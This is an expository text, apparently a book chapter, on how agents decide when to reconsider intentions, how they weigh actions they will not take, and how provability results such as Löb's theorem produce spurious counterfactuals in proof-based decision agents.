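The loop does not specify when an agent should drop an intention. A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it believes success has become impossible. The chapter illustrates the difficulty with a household robot called Willie. One version fetches a beer even after its owner has said "never mind". A later version drops a commitment only when it is fulfilled or impossible, so it smashes the bottle to make fetching the beer impossible.

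How often should an agent reconsider? Suppose the delivery robot takes the corridor plan from its library and leaves at 11:50. The outcome depends on its policy:

| Policy | What the robot does | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsider only when the plan ends or fails | Ignores the message, meets the locked door at 11:52, turns back | just after 12:00 |
| Stop for 15 seconds to reconsider after every 15 seconds of driving | Turns back at 11:51, then keeps stopping all the way across the courtyard | about 12:04 |
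| Reconsider on any message about a door on the route | Turns back at 11:51 and drives without stopping | about 11:58 |

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested the first two kinds of policy in a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and its effectiveness is the share of the available points that it wins. *Bold* agents reconsidered only after finishing their current plan, while *cautious* ones reconsidered after every action. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent.

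According to Wooldridge's chapter, bold agents did well in slowly changing worlds, where cautious ones wasted time reconsidering intentions that were still sound. In rapidly changing worlds, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed when a hole was about to be out of reach and when a better one had opened up. This second result depends on how long planning takes, because an agent that replans after every step will hardly score at all if making a plan takes longer than a hole lasts. The experiment also used a single, simple scored task, so it is stronger evidence that the best degree of commitment depends on the environment than that any particular setting would suit a robot with parcels.

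The third policy in the table needs a separate check that decides whether to reconsider. Ideally, this check would trigger deliberation exactly when deliberation would change the agent's intentions. The agent cannot know that for certain without deliberating, so the check has to rely on a quicker test, such as whether a message mentions a door on the route. With that test, the robot will not reconsider when a message reports an important change the designer did not foresee, such as the laboratory having moved.

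### No inference at run time

By the mid-1980s some researchers had concluded that reasoning itself was the problem. David Chapman had proved results suggesting that even refined planning methods would be unusable under time pressure, and Rodney Brooks at MIT had become frustrated with how mobile robots were controlled. Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need the explicit representations or explicit abstract reasoning that McCarthy's tradition proposed, and that it emerges from a system's interaction with its surroundings. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) also argued that the design of computers had led researchers to a model of thought completely different from intelligence in biological systems.

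Brooks's robots ran layers of simple behaviours side by side, with basic ones such as avoiding obstacles taking precedence. They sensed the world continually, so they had no stored description to go out of date. One roamed the laboratory collecting empty drinks cans. Wooldridge and Jennings remark that these robots used very little computation to do tasks that would have been impressive for systems with symbolic reasoning.

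A delivery robot in this style might have one layer that avoids obstacles and another that heads for a radio beacon in the laboratory. It leaves at 11:50 without reasoning first and reaches the east door at 11:52. The door is locked, and the obstacle layer treats it as a wall. The courtyard route first leads away from the beacon, so the robot may move up and down the corridor until noon. A designer can add a behaviour for locked doors, but only after anticipating the problem.

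Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling also removed inference from the running agent, but they used logic to design the agent. A programmer describes in sentences what the inputs mean, what is always true and how the world changes, and a compiler turns this description into a digital circuit. Suppose an input bit is on whenever it is raining, rain makes the ground wet, and wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The compiler can produce a circuit whose output bit is on only if the ground is wet. The circuit needs one bit of memory, which rain switches on and sunshine without rain switches off. It contains no sentence about rain, and one can prove how long it takes to respond.

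In the parcel example, the compiled circuit could turn the robot round as soon as the message about the door arrived, and the robot would reach the laboratory at 11:58. The reasoning about routes still has to happen, but when no parcel is waiting. If both routes are closed and the description covered only one closure at a time, the circuit cannot work out that it should ask somebody to carry the parcel upstairs.

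Kowalski and Sadri, defending logic against Brooks, similarly argued that rules linking conditions directly to actions can be a compiled form of goals and beliefs. Kowalski's chapter *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More* gives an example from the London underground. A passenger has the goal of getting help in an emergency, and believes that pressing the alarm button alerts the driver and that alerting the driver gets help. Reasoning in advance turns these into the single rule "if there is an emergency, press the button". More reasoning in advance yields separate rules for fires, attacks, accidents and sudden illness, which the passenger can apply even faster but which take up more memory.

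The compiled rule no longer mentions help. A passenger who has only the rule might not realise anything is wrong if the button is broken, and the rule won't lead them to a better way of calling for help if one becomes available. Kowalski therefore recommends keeping the original sentences, so that one can correct and recompile them when circumstances change. This adapts McCarthy's earlier argument for stating facts rather than giving orders to an agent that has to act quickly.

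Kowalski and Sadri acknowledged limits to this reply. Not all goals whose definitions refer back to themselves can be compiled away. For example, a robot can reach a room if it can reach a neighbouring room and the door between them is open, and its route may pass through any number of rooms. An agent may also learn its rules directly from experience, without anyone having had the corresponding goals and beliefs in mind. So the reply does not refute Brooks's claim that robots can manage without reasoning, but it does show that the absence of sentences in a robot is poor evidence that logic was of no use in building it.

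The two sides also disagreed less than their slogans suggested. The historical study *Intelligence without Representation*, which shares its main title with Brooks's best-known paper, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread that paper as rejecting all representation. Brooks allowed partial models of the world but rejected traditional schemes of representation and explicit goals inside the machine, and a compiled rule about alarm buttons contains no explicit goal either.

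### Acting on an unfinished proof

All these agents treat an unfinished proof as worthless. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, showed that an unfinished proof can be evidence about whether the conclusion is true, and that an agent can use this evidence to decide whether to keep reasoning.

They used a propositional prover that looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. Suppose the robot wants to know whether it follows that the courtyard gate is open. The prover writes down the premises and the denial of the conclusion:

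- The east door is open or the courtyard gate is open.
- The east door is not open.
- The courtyard gate is not open.

It then tries to pick one statement from each line without contradicting itself. Picking "the east door is open" from the first line contradicts the second line, and picking "the courtyard gate is open" contradicts the third. Both choices lead to a contradiction, so the conclusion follows. If either choice had avoided contradiction, the conclusion would not follow.

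With 20 lines of three statements each, there are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, paths. A contradiction at the fifth line rules out all 14 million paths that begin with the same five statements, so the prover can track how much of the space it has covered. The more it covers without finding an open path, the more likely it is that none exists.

To find out how much more likely, Horvitz and Klein generated 750 random problems of this size. The conclusion followed in 30% of them. In 20% of the rest, the prover had still found no open path after covering two fifths of the space. So out of 100 such problems, the prover would have found no open path by that point in the 30 where the conclusion follows and in 14 of the other 70. The probability that the conclusion follows, given that no open path has been found by then, is therefore 30/44, or about 0.68. Sorting the statements by a rule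 of thumb beforehand exposed open paths sooner, so finding none after the same amount of searching gave a probability of 0.84.

Now suppose the robot has a safe action worth 60 whatever happens, and a risky one worth 100 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. If p is the probability that the formula is true, the risky action is worth 100p on average, which exceeds 60 when p is above 0.6. Horvitz and Klein give this threshold in general as L/(L + G), where L is how much worse the risky action is than the safe one if the formula is false, and G is how much better it is if the formula is true. Here L is 60 and G is 40, so the threshold is 0.6.

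Before any reasoning, p is 0.3 and the robot should choose the safe action. After two fifths of the search, p is 0.68. If the robot has to act then, it should take the risk even though it has no proof.

If the robot does not have to act yet, it can compare the value of more reasoning with what it would lose by delaying. Finishing the search would tell it for certain which action is better. It would then get 100 with probability 0.68 and 60 otherwise, an average of about 87, compared with 68 for acting now. Finishing is therefore worthwhile if delaying would lose less than about 19. A shorter search is worth less. If it has a 10% chance of finding an open path, it is worth 6, because the robot would have that chance of getting 60 instead of nothing.

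Horvitz and Klein warn that looking only one short step ahead can mislead the agent. Suppose p is 0.5, so the robot currently prefers the safe action. A short search with a 10% chance of finding an open path could raise p only to 0.56. The robot would choose the safe action either way, so the search appears worthless. A longer search with a 30% chance could raise p to 0.71, and the robot would then switch. That search is worth 8 before accounting for delay, but an agent that judged each short step separately would never carry it out.

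The test problems involved only four basic sentences, so a program could have settled each one by checking 16 cases. They were also random, so an agent whose real problems differ will have the wrong starting probability unless somebody collects new data. In first-order logic, the search space can keep growing as the prover works, so the amount left to search may have no meaningful value. Horvitz and Klein thought one could estimate the size of the space statistically, but left that for later work. Provers such as QA3, which derive new sentences until they reach a contradiction, give no comparable indication of how close they are to finishing.

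The 0.68 is the probability that the conclusion *follows from the premises*. If it does not follow, the courtyard gate may still be open, because the premises may not settle the question. Giving the risky action a value of 0 in that case is therefore right only if the premises settle whether the gate is open.

Deciding whether to keep reasoning also takes time. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem, and an agent that also tried to decide how long to spend on that choice would be no better off. Horvitz and other researchers usually kept the calculation manageable by looking only a little way ahead or by doing part of it in advance. Such shortcuts can work well, as in chess programs that limit how far they look ahead, but they are not guaranteed to be the best ones.

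Russell and Subramanian propose that the designer answer this question instead of the agent. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environment it is meant for. Such a program may reason badly about a particular parcel, as long as no alternative would do better on average over the whole range of deliveries. They showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. Nobody knows how to find the best program for an agent in an ordinary building, but a designer can still compare two candidates by running both.

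This conflicts with McCarthy's preference for working on the epistemological problem before the heuristic one. Russell and Subramanian thought McCarthy was probably right for the early years of the field. But they suspected, though they admitted they had no proof, that a simple design that eventually finds the right answer may be a poor starting point for one that has to find a good answer by a deadline.

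## How can a program weigh actions that it will not take?

Before it left the post room, the delivery robot compared the corridor with the courtyard. It runs a deterministic program, so its code, memory and messages already settled which route it would take. If it takes the courtyard, "the robot takes the corridor" is false, and no run of the same program with the same memory and messages would make it true. To choose well, the program still needs a sensible prediction of what would happen if the robot took the corridor.

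The "if ... then" of standard logic does not give a program a way to weigh actions it will not take. A conditional counts as true whenever its first part is false, so when a robot will not take the corridor, "if the robot takes the corridor, it arrives early" and "if the robot takes the corridor, it explodes" are both true.

The robot could instead calculate how likely it is to arrive on time, given that it takes the corridor, but this runs into similar trouble. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that the calculation divides by the probability of taking the corridor, so an agent that knows it won't do so gets 0/0. Making the agent slightly unpredictable doesn't help much. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, its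 hardware has been disturbed, and it should pay to be reset. The best action therefore looks bad, although it would do no harm.

### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". They treat the world as a system of connected automata, each a simple machine whose next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. One of the automata is the agent. To find out what the agent can do, they replace its output lines with free inputs, which can carry any signal. The agent *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually make the condition true.

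Their example has three automata, which all start in state 0:

- Automaton 1 sends the signal 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step.
- Automaton 2 is a counter. At each step it adds the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 always sends 0.

The counter goes 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so it never reads 1. Automaton 1 can make it read 1, because the counter would read 1 if we cut the line from automaton 1 and sent a 1 at the first step instead of a 2. Automaton 3 can't, because if we cut its line instead, automaton 1 still sends its 2 at the first step, and the counter never goes down.

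So automaton 1 can make the counter read 1, but it won't. McCarthy (2000) returned to this example and took the phrase "I can, but I won't" from Sarah McCarthy, aged four. The two halves are compatible because "won't" describes the original system, while "can" describes the one with the cut line, in which nothing determines the agent's signals.

McCarthy and Hayes thought this was roughly the right notion for an agent that decides by reasoning. Such an agent has not worked out in advance what it will do, so it may as well consider everything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. This makes the comparison useful to the agent, but the definition does not depend on the agent's ignorance. Someone who had read automaton 1's code and knew it would send a 2 could still work out what sending a 1 would do.

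*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) expresses the same idea in the situation calculus. "Greedy John" has two actions, one leading to a situation in which he has $2 million and the other to one in which he has $1 million. These premises leave open what John does. Adding the premise that he does whatever leads to the situation he prefers implies that he takes the $2 million. The premise about the other action remains informative because it describes John's wealth in a named situation, and is not a conditional with a false first part.

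In McCarthy's sense of the word, whether a program chooses depends on how it works internally. He noted that a noughts-and-crosses program that looks up every move in a table could play exactly like one that compares moves, but only the second would be choosing.

### Where to cut

Suppose we draw the boundary between a person and the world at the joints. Some sequence of joint movements would carry them over a building, so by this definition they can jump over it. If we instead draw the boundary where nerve signals leave the spinal cord for the muscles, they can't jump over the building, but they can ride a unicycle even if they have never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep them upright.

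McCarthy and Hayes also imagined cutting at an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. Under this cut, a person who doesn't know the President's private number cannot dial it, although they could dial the same digits if somebody read them out. Even this cut does not explain why someone says "I cannot go without saying goodbye" when leaving would hurt a child's feelings. Each narrower notion of "can" rules out more actions. Under the narrowest, people could do only what they actually do, so it would not help them choose. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that people use several notions of "can" and that looking for the best one was a mistake.

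A similar choice arises when the agent receives signals from outside. Suppose one of two doors is locked each day, and a message tells the robot which. No fixed sequence of movements gets it through every day, but a program that reads the message could. McCarthy and Hayes defined one notion of "can" that requires a fixed sequence and another that lets the agent's outputs depend on its inputs, but did not know which was preferable.

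Replacing the agent's computation with a free input can also remove something the agent ought to consider. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that may overheat, where some actions require more computation than others. A model that cuts out the computation may also leave out the heat from that computation.

Someone has to decide which part of the world is the agent before cutting its lines. McCarthy and Hayes imagined two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people. The other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another, so it gets different answers about what each part can do. The first Martian can argue that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that after the meeting the heads stop interacting with one another but each still interacts with its body.

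They supported this with a counting argument. Very few automata can be split into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so a world that has one such split is very unlikely to have a second, quite different one. This is a fair reason to divide the world into people rather than Martian head-clusters, but it is less helpful for a program that runs on several machines at once.

Their last difficulty concerns result(p, σ, s), the situation that follows when p carries out σ in s. They imagined asking someone how they would feel if they challenged another man to a duel and the other man accepted. The person might reply that they can't imagine the state of mind in which they would do it, and that their feelings would depend on whether the words had come out as though somebody else controlled their voice or they had taken a drug that made them belligerent. So the result of an action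 that will not occur is determined only by a particular representation of the world, not by the world itself.

This matters less for many everyday choices. Someone offers Mr Smith $250 for his car, and he isn't going to accept. Smith can work out enough about the sale to turn it down, even though nothing determines what his mood would be afterward or how quickly he would get back to his office.

### A predictor in the world

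Modern theories of causation use much the same cut. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) models the world as a set of equations, one for each variable. To find what an action would cause, one deletes the equation that determines the action and sets the action to a constant in all the others. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected utility after this change. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence that the agent has taken it.

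The two can give different answers. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of a higher cancer risk, since smokers probably have the gene. But the cut removes the link between the gene and smoking, so anyone who enjoys smoking may as well smoke. Here the cut seems to give the right answer. It also solves the problem with the cosmic rays, because an action set from outside is not evidence of damage.

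It is much less clear that the cut gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem, which *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced to philosophers. A participant faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor with a very good record put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the participant would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

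People who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1 million, and people who take both nearly always get $1,000. By this reasoning, taking one box has the higher average payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But the contents of the opaque box are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Cutting the participant's output lines supports taking both, since nothing the participant does now can affect the prediction.

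If the participant is a program and the predictor runs a copy of its code, the two outputs must match. But the cut compares outcomes in which they differ, such as taking both boxes and finding the million. A program that relies on the cut takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the program gets $1,000.

The Martians' test counts two copies of a program in separate buildings as separate parts if they exchange no signals. But copies that receive the same inputs must make the same choice, so the test does not help here. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot running one of the copies should act as though its decisions control both robots.

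Some dispute that the cut gives the wrong answer. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. Neal argues that a realistic predictor would rely on statistical patterns among people, and that a participant should then take both boxes. But a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, so participants could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. A simulated choice causes the opaque box to be full or empty, so even causal decision theory then recommends taking one box. For example, suppose a participant gives each possibility an even chance and cares about what the real person receives. On average, taking one box gains $500,000 from the chance that they are the simulation and loses $500 from the chance that they are the real person.

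This is a good reply when the predictor runs a simulation. But a predictor might work out what a short program will do by reasoning about its code, as a mathematician can find the sum of the first million numbers without adding them one by one. In that case, there is no simulated participant that the program could mistake itself for.

### Searching for proofs about oneself

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, took a different approach, in which nobody has to choose where to cut. The world is a program, world(), that returns a utility. The agent is another program, agent(), which world() calls. Newcomb's problem then looks like this, where returning 1 means taking the opaque box and returning 2 means taking both:

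```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    transparent = 1000
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + transparent
```

The agent has the source code of both programs. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U". When the search ends, it returns the action A from the theorem with the largest utility U.

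Two such theorems are easy to prove here:

- Suppose agent()==1. The first line puts 1,000,000 in the opaque box, and the program returns 1,000,000.
- Suppose agent()==2. The first line leaves the opaque box empty, and the program returns 0 + 1,000, which is 1,000.

The agent returns 1 and gets 1,000,000. The proofs don't depend on how agent() works. Each one assumes a single output, which both the predictor and the participant use. The agent therefore never considers getting 1,001,000 by taking both boxes after the predictor expected it to take one.

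### Why a rejected action gets only one utility

Since the agent returns 1, "agent()==2" is false. The theorem that taking both boxes yields 1,000 is therefore true, but so is the statement that taking both boxes yields 2,000,000. If the agent proved the second statement as well, it would take both boxes. The following argument shows why it doesn't:

1. Suppose the theory proved a second utility for taking both boxes, say 5.
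2. Taking both boxes would then imply that world() returns both 1,000 and 5, so the theory could prove that the agent does not take both.
3. A false supposition implies everything, so the theory could also prove that taking both boxes yields 2,000,000.
4. The agent would find this proof and take both boxes, because 2,000,000 is more than 1,000,000.
5. By tracing the agent's program step by step, the theory could then prove that the agent takes both boxes, which contradicts step 2.

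A consistent theory therefore has no proof of a second utility that is short enough to leave room for steps 2 and 3 within the agent's limit. The argument depends on the agent taking the *highest* utility it finds, because any proof that the agent will avoid an action then becomes a reason to take that action.

The agent cannot use this argument to prove that it will return 1 and then prove anything at all about returning 2, because the argument assumes that the theory is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that traced the agent's whole search would not need this assumption, but it would be far longer than the proofs the agent examines. This limit on what the agent can prove gives a precise form to McCarthy and Hayes's remark that a reasoning agent does not know in advance what it will do.

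The argument shows that each action gets only one utility, but not that the utility is right. In Newcomb's problem it is right, because the correct theorems have short proofs and rule out any others. But even true statements can give an action the wrong utility. A reader of Slepnev's post gave the example of a world that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose an adviser tells the agent that returning 1 yields 1 and that returning 2 yields 5. An agent that trusts the adviser returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Both of the adviser's statements turn out to be true, but the first is true only because the agent did not return 1.

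Another reader suggested adding the action rule to the theory as a premise: if one action yields more than another, the agent does not take the worse one. This makes the theory inconsistent. The theory would prove that the agent does not take both boxes, and therefore that taking both boxes yields 2,000,000. By the same premise, the agent would not take one box either, since that yields only 1,000,000, but the agent has to do one or the other. The rule that picks the largest utility therefore has to stay in the program that runs the theory, where the agent's proofs cannot use it as a premise.

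### What the agent has to know

In the program above, the predictor calls agent() by name. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) replaces that call with agent2(), a separate program that returns the same output as agent() but may have very different code. Cutting the lines only where agent() appears by name would miss the predictor. Slepnev's agent can still find the two theorems, but only if it first proves that agent2() and agent() always return the same number, which generally requires knowing the code of both. If it can't, it finds no definite utility for either action, and its choice depends on the default the designer added.

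The same thing happens if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, because then neither action guarantees a particular utility. The agent could estimate probabilities instead of looking for proofs, but the example of the misleading adviser shows that even accurate estimates would not necessarily be safe. Causal decision theory does specify what to do when the predictor is imperfect, although its critics dislike the answer.

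Slepnev's agent also needs enough time to examine every proof up to a length that includes proofs of the theorems it uses. Slepnev called the method completely impractical and suggested that a more realistic agent might listen to proofs, for example by reading books on game theory, instead of searching for them. Such an agent would be much like the Missouri program.

The first version of world() can be solved with far less computation by replacing every call to agent() with 1, running the program, doing the same with 2, and comparing the results. When a reader asked what the proof search added to this, Slepnev admitted that it added little except in cases like agent2(). So this kind of cutting can solve Newcomb's problem if one cuts in every place that depends on the agent's decision. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that cuts at the output of the *algorithm*, so that changing the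 output changes both the action and the prediction, but they could not say in general how to represent such logical connections in a causal diagram. Slepnev's agent finds the connections by proof, so the programmer doesn't need to specify them.

The two accounts also differ in what "could" means. For McCarthy and Hayes, a greenhouse program could open the vent if, with its output line cut, some signal sent down the line in its place would open the vent. This remains true even if the program learns that it will keep the vent shut. For Slepnev's agent, an action is an option only as long as the agent cannot rule it out. If the agent proves that it will not open the vent, it can also prove that opening the vent would kill every plant. Such a theorem is called a *spurious counterfactual*. Some later designs guard against it with the *chicken rule*, which makes the agent immediately take any action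 it proves it will not take.

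## How can valid proofs lead an agent to the worse action?

Suppose a program can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. Its theory describes its own source code and the world's, and every premise is true. Some programs of this kind take the five because they prove that if they take the ten, they get nothing. The proof is valid, and the theorem is true because the program does not take the ten, and in classical logic an if-statement is true whenever its condition is false.

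Researchers in agent foundations call this the *five-and-ten problem*, and the theorem about the ten is a spurious counterfactual. Löb's theorem explains why the program can prove such a theorem without first finding an independent reason to take the five.

### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts a theory will accept, for each sentence S, that if the theory proves S, then S is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs can prove "if S is provable, then S" only when it already proves S. This result is known as Löb's theorem.

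The argument uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Gödel's method for constructing sentences about themselves guarantees that there is one. Suppose the theory proves "if S is provable, then S". The rest follows inside the theory:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "L is provable" is provable too, because the theory can verify a proof.
2. L and "L is provable" together yield S, so S is provable.
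3. If S is provable, then S. So S holds.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L is provable, then S. That is equivalent to L, so the theory has now proved L.
5. Since the theory has proved L, it also proves "L is provable", and the two together yield S.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the theorem as □(□A → A) → □A, where □ means "it is provable that". The formula first appeared in a 1963 paper by Smiley that was about the logical basis of ethics and did not consider arithmetic.

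Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Since 0 is not 1, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory to which Löb's theorem applies can prove its own consistency.

An agent that acts on its proofs can make a sentence about its own action true by proving it, which proofs do not usually do. If the agent's proof system can prove that such a sentence is true if it is provable, then by Löb's theorem the system also proves the sentence itself.

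### How the agent proves that it takes the five

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, derives the problem line by line. UDT, or updateless decision theory, evaluates an action by supposing that the agent's algorithm outputs it. For each note, the agent looks for a theorem of the form "if the agent takes this note, the utility is u" and stops at the first one it finds. It then takes the note whose theorem gives the higher utility.

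1. From the world's code, the theory proves that if the agent takes the five, it gets 5.
2. The theory also proves that the agent finds this theorem.
3. Now suppose that "the agent takes the five" is provable.
4. Then "the agent does not take the ten" is provable, because it can take only one note.
5. Then "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is provable, because its first part is provably false.
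6. The agent finds this theorem before it finds that taking the ten yields 10.
7. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
8. So if "the agent takes the five" is provable, the agent takes the five.
9. By Löb's theorem, "the agent takes the five" is provable.

If the theory is sound, the agent therefore takes the five.

Steps 2 and 6 require more than the others because they concern what the agent finds, not just what is provable. Step 6 requires the theory to prove that the agent would find a proof that the ten yields 0 before any proof that it yields something else. An agent whose theory proves this much about the order of its own search can be led to the worse action. Benson-Tilsen notes that these steps cannot always be available, since otherwise a parallel argument would prove that the agent takes the ten, and the theory would be inconsistent.

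Demski and Garrabrant describe a simpler agent that goes wrong without this knowledge. It spends a long time looking for a proof that the five yields x, the ten yields y, and x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "the five yields 5 and the ten yields 0". If P is provable, the agent finds a suitable proof and takes the five, which makes P true. P is therefore provable by Löb's theorem.

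This agent takes the ten by default, so it would take the right note after a short search, but given enough time it always takes the five. More thinking does not correct the error, because the agent never takes the ten and so never finds out what it would have gained by doing so.

### Why Slepnev's search avoided the problem

Slepnev's 2010 agent acts on the highest utility it finds within its length limit, so a proof that it will not take the ten would give it a reason to take the ten. Step 7 of Benson-Tilsen's derivation therefore fails for this agent.

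The problem returns if the agent accepts the first utility proved for each action. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, in which taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If the inference system begins by listing "taking one box yields 0" and "taking both yields 1,000", an agent that stops there takes both boxes, and both statements are then true. The agent's choice can therefore depend on the order in which the system produces its theorems, even if they are all true.

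Setting the length limit too low also removes the guarantee, because the argument for Slepnev's agent works only if the genuine theorems have proofs well within the limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant" that one cannot derive from the world's code alone. Demski and Garrabrant point out that making the world harder to predict lengthens the genuine proofs but hardly affects the spurious ones, since a proof that the agent does not take the ten can ignore what the world would do if the agent took it. A limit that was high enough for a simple world may therefore allow the proof of a spurious theorem about a complicated one but exclude the proof of the genuine theorem that would have conflicted with it.

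### A proof from somebody else

An agent could check proofs that others supply instead of searching for proofs itself, as McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program does. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how a supplier of valid proofs can mislead such an agent.

In this example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent takes an action if it receives a valid proof that the action yields some utility u and that not taking it yields at most u. If the proof fails, the agent works out the problem itself. This policy looks careful because the agent requires a proof that its action is best.

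Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it does not take action 1, it gets at most 5". The supplier is a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X.

1. Suppose X is provable. The supplier then finds a proof and passes it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, takes action 1 and gets 5.
3. The first half of X is now true. The second half is true as well, because the agent did take action 1.
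4. So if X is provable, X is true, and the theory can prove this. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The supplier therefore finds its proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. Someone who gives the Missouri program proofs about a greenhouse can make it do only what its premises support, but that protection largely disappears when the proofs are about the program's own response to them.

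This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it gives the agent the 10. The natural proof that another action is better must follow that calculation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length. A prover that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action, so a good result is no evidence that the agent reasoned well.

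### The chicken rule

Nesov proposed a remedy in 2011, called the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent considers utilities, it checks whether its theory *refutes* an action, meaning that the theory proves the agent will not take it. If so, the agent takes that action at once. Doing the opposite of what is predicted is also the trick behind the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt.

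Slepnev's 2011 post builds the rule into a complete agent:

1. If the theory refutes some action, take it.
2. Otherwise, find a utility for each action that the theory proves it yields. If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The agent consults a *provability oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given sentence is provable. No computer can do this, but assuming an oracle lets us study the design without limiting the length of proofs.

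Slepnev used two lemmas to show that the agent solves Newcomb's problem, and both also apply to the choice between the two notes. The first is that the theory proves the genuine theorems, which are that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. These theorems follow from the world's code, whatever the agent's code is.

The second lemma is that the theory proves no other utility for either note. Suppose it proved that taking the ten yields 0. It also proves that taking the ten yields 10, and the agent cannot get both, so the theory would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The agent would then take an action that the theory had proved it does not take, making one of the theorems false. This cannot happen if the theory is sound. The agent therefore finds only the utilities 5 and 10, and takes the ten.

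With a sound theory, the agent never applies the rule. The rule works because the agent *would* apply it.

Slepnev's post originally referred to consistency, but a reader pointed out that the argument needs soundness. If the theory proves that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes it, then the theory has proved something false, but it is inconsistent only if it also proves that the agent takes the ten. The theory cannot prove the second lemma, because it would have to prove that its own theorems are true. A person who assumes that the theory is sound can prove which note the agent takes, but the agent cannot.

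Nesov also described a version without an oracle. Suppose the genuine theorems have proofs of length at most L, and the agent searches in order of length. Any spurious theorem the agent finds before it decides also has a proof of length at most L. Combining the two proofs gives a refutation of the action that is a little over 2L long, so the agent only needs to check for refutations up to that length before it looks at utilities. However, the designer has to know L, and a reader objected that changing how far the agent checks changes the agent's code, which might change L. Nesov accepted that this was possible, so the designer needs a value of L that is still large enough after the change.

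### When the agent knows its search order

Benson-Tilsen asked how an agent without the chicken rule behaves if it knows the order of its search. This agent also has a provability oracle. For each action, it tests a list of possible utilities in turn until it finds one that the theory proves the action yields, and it records that utility. After doing this for every action, it takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

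For any action, the agent can record only the real utility or the first one it tests. If it records a utility other than the real one, the theory proves two different utilities for the action, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't take it. The theory then also proves that the action would yield any utility the agent tests, so the first test succeeds and the agent records that utility.

Suppose the agent tests utility 1 first for the five and utility 0 first for the ten:

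| Action | Real utility | Tested first | Recorded if the theory refutes the action | Recorded otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the five | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Take the ten | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the theory proves that the agent does not take the ten. The agent then records 0 for the ten and either 1 or 5 for the five, so it does not take the ten. The theory can prove all this, so it proves that if "the agent does not take the ten" is provable, then the agent does not take the ten. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes the five.

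No action in this world yields 0 or 1, yet these numbers determine which action the agent takes. If the agent tested 0 first for the five and 1 first for the ten, the same argument would rule out taking the five, and the agent would take the ten.

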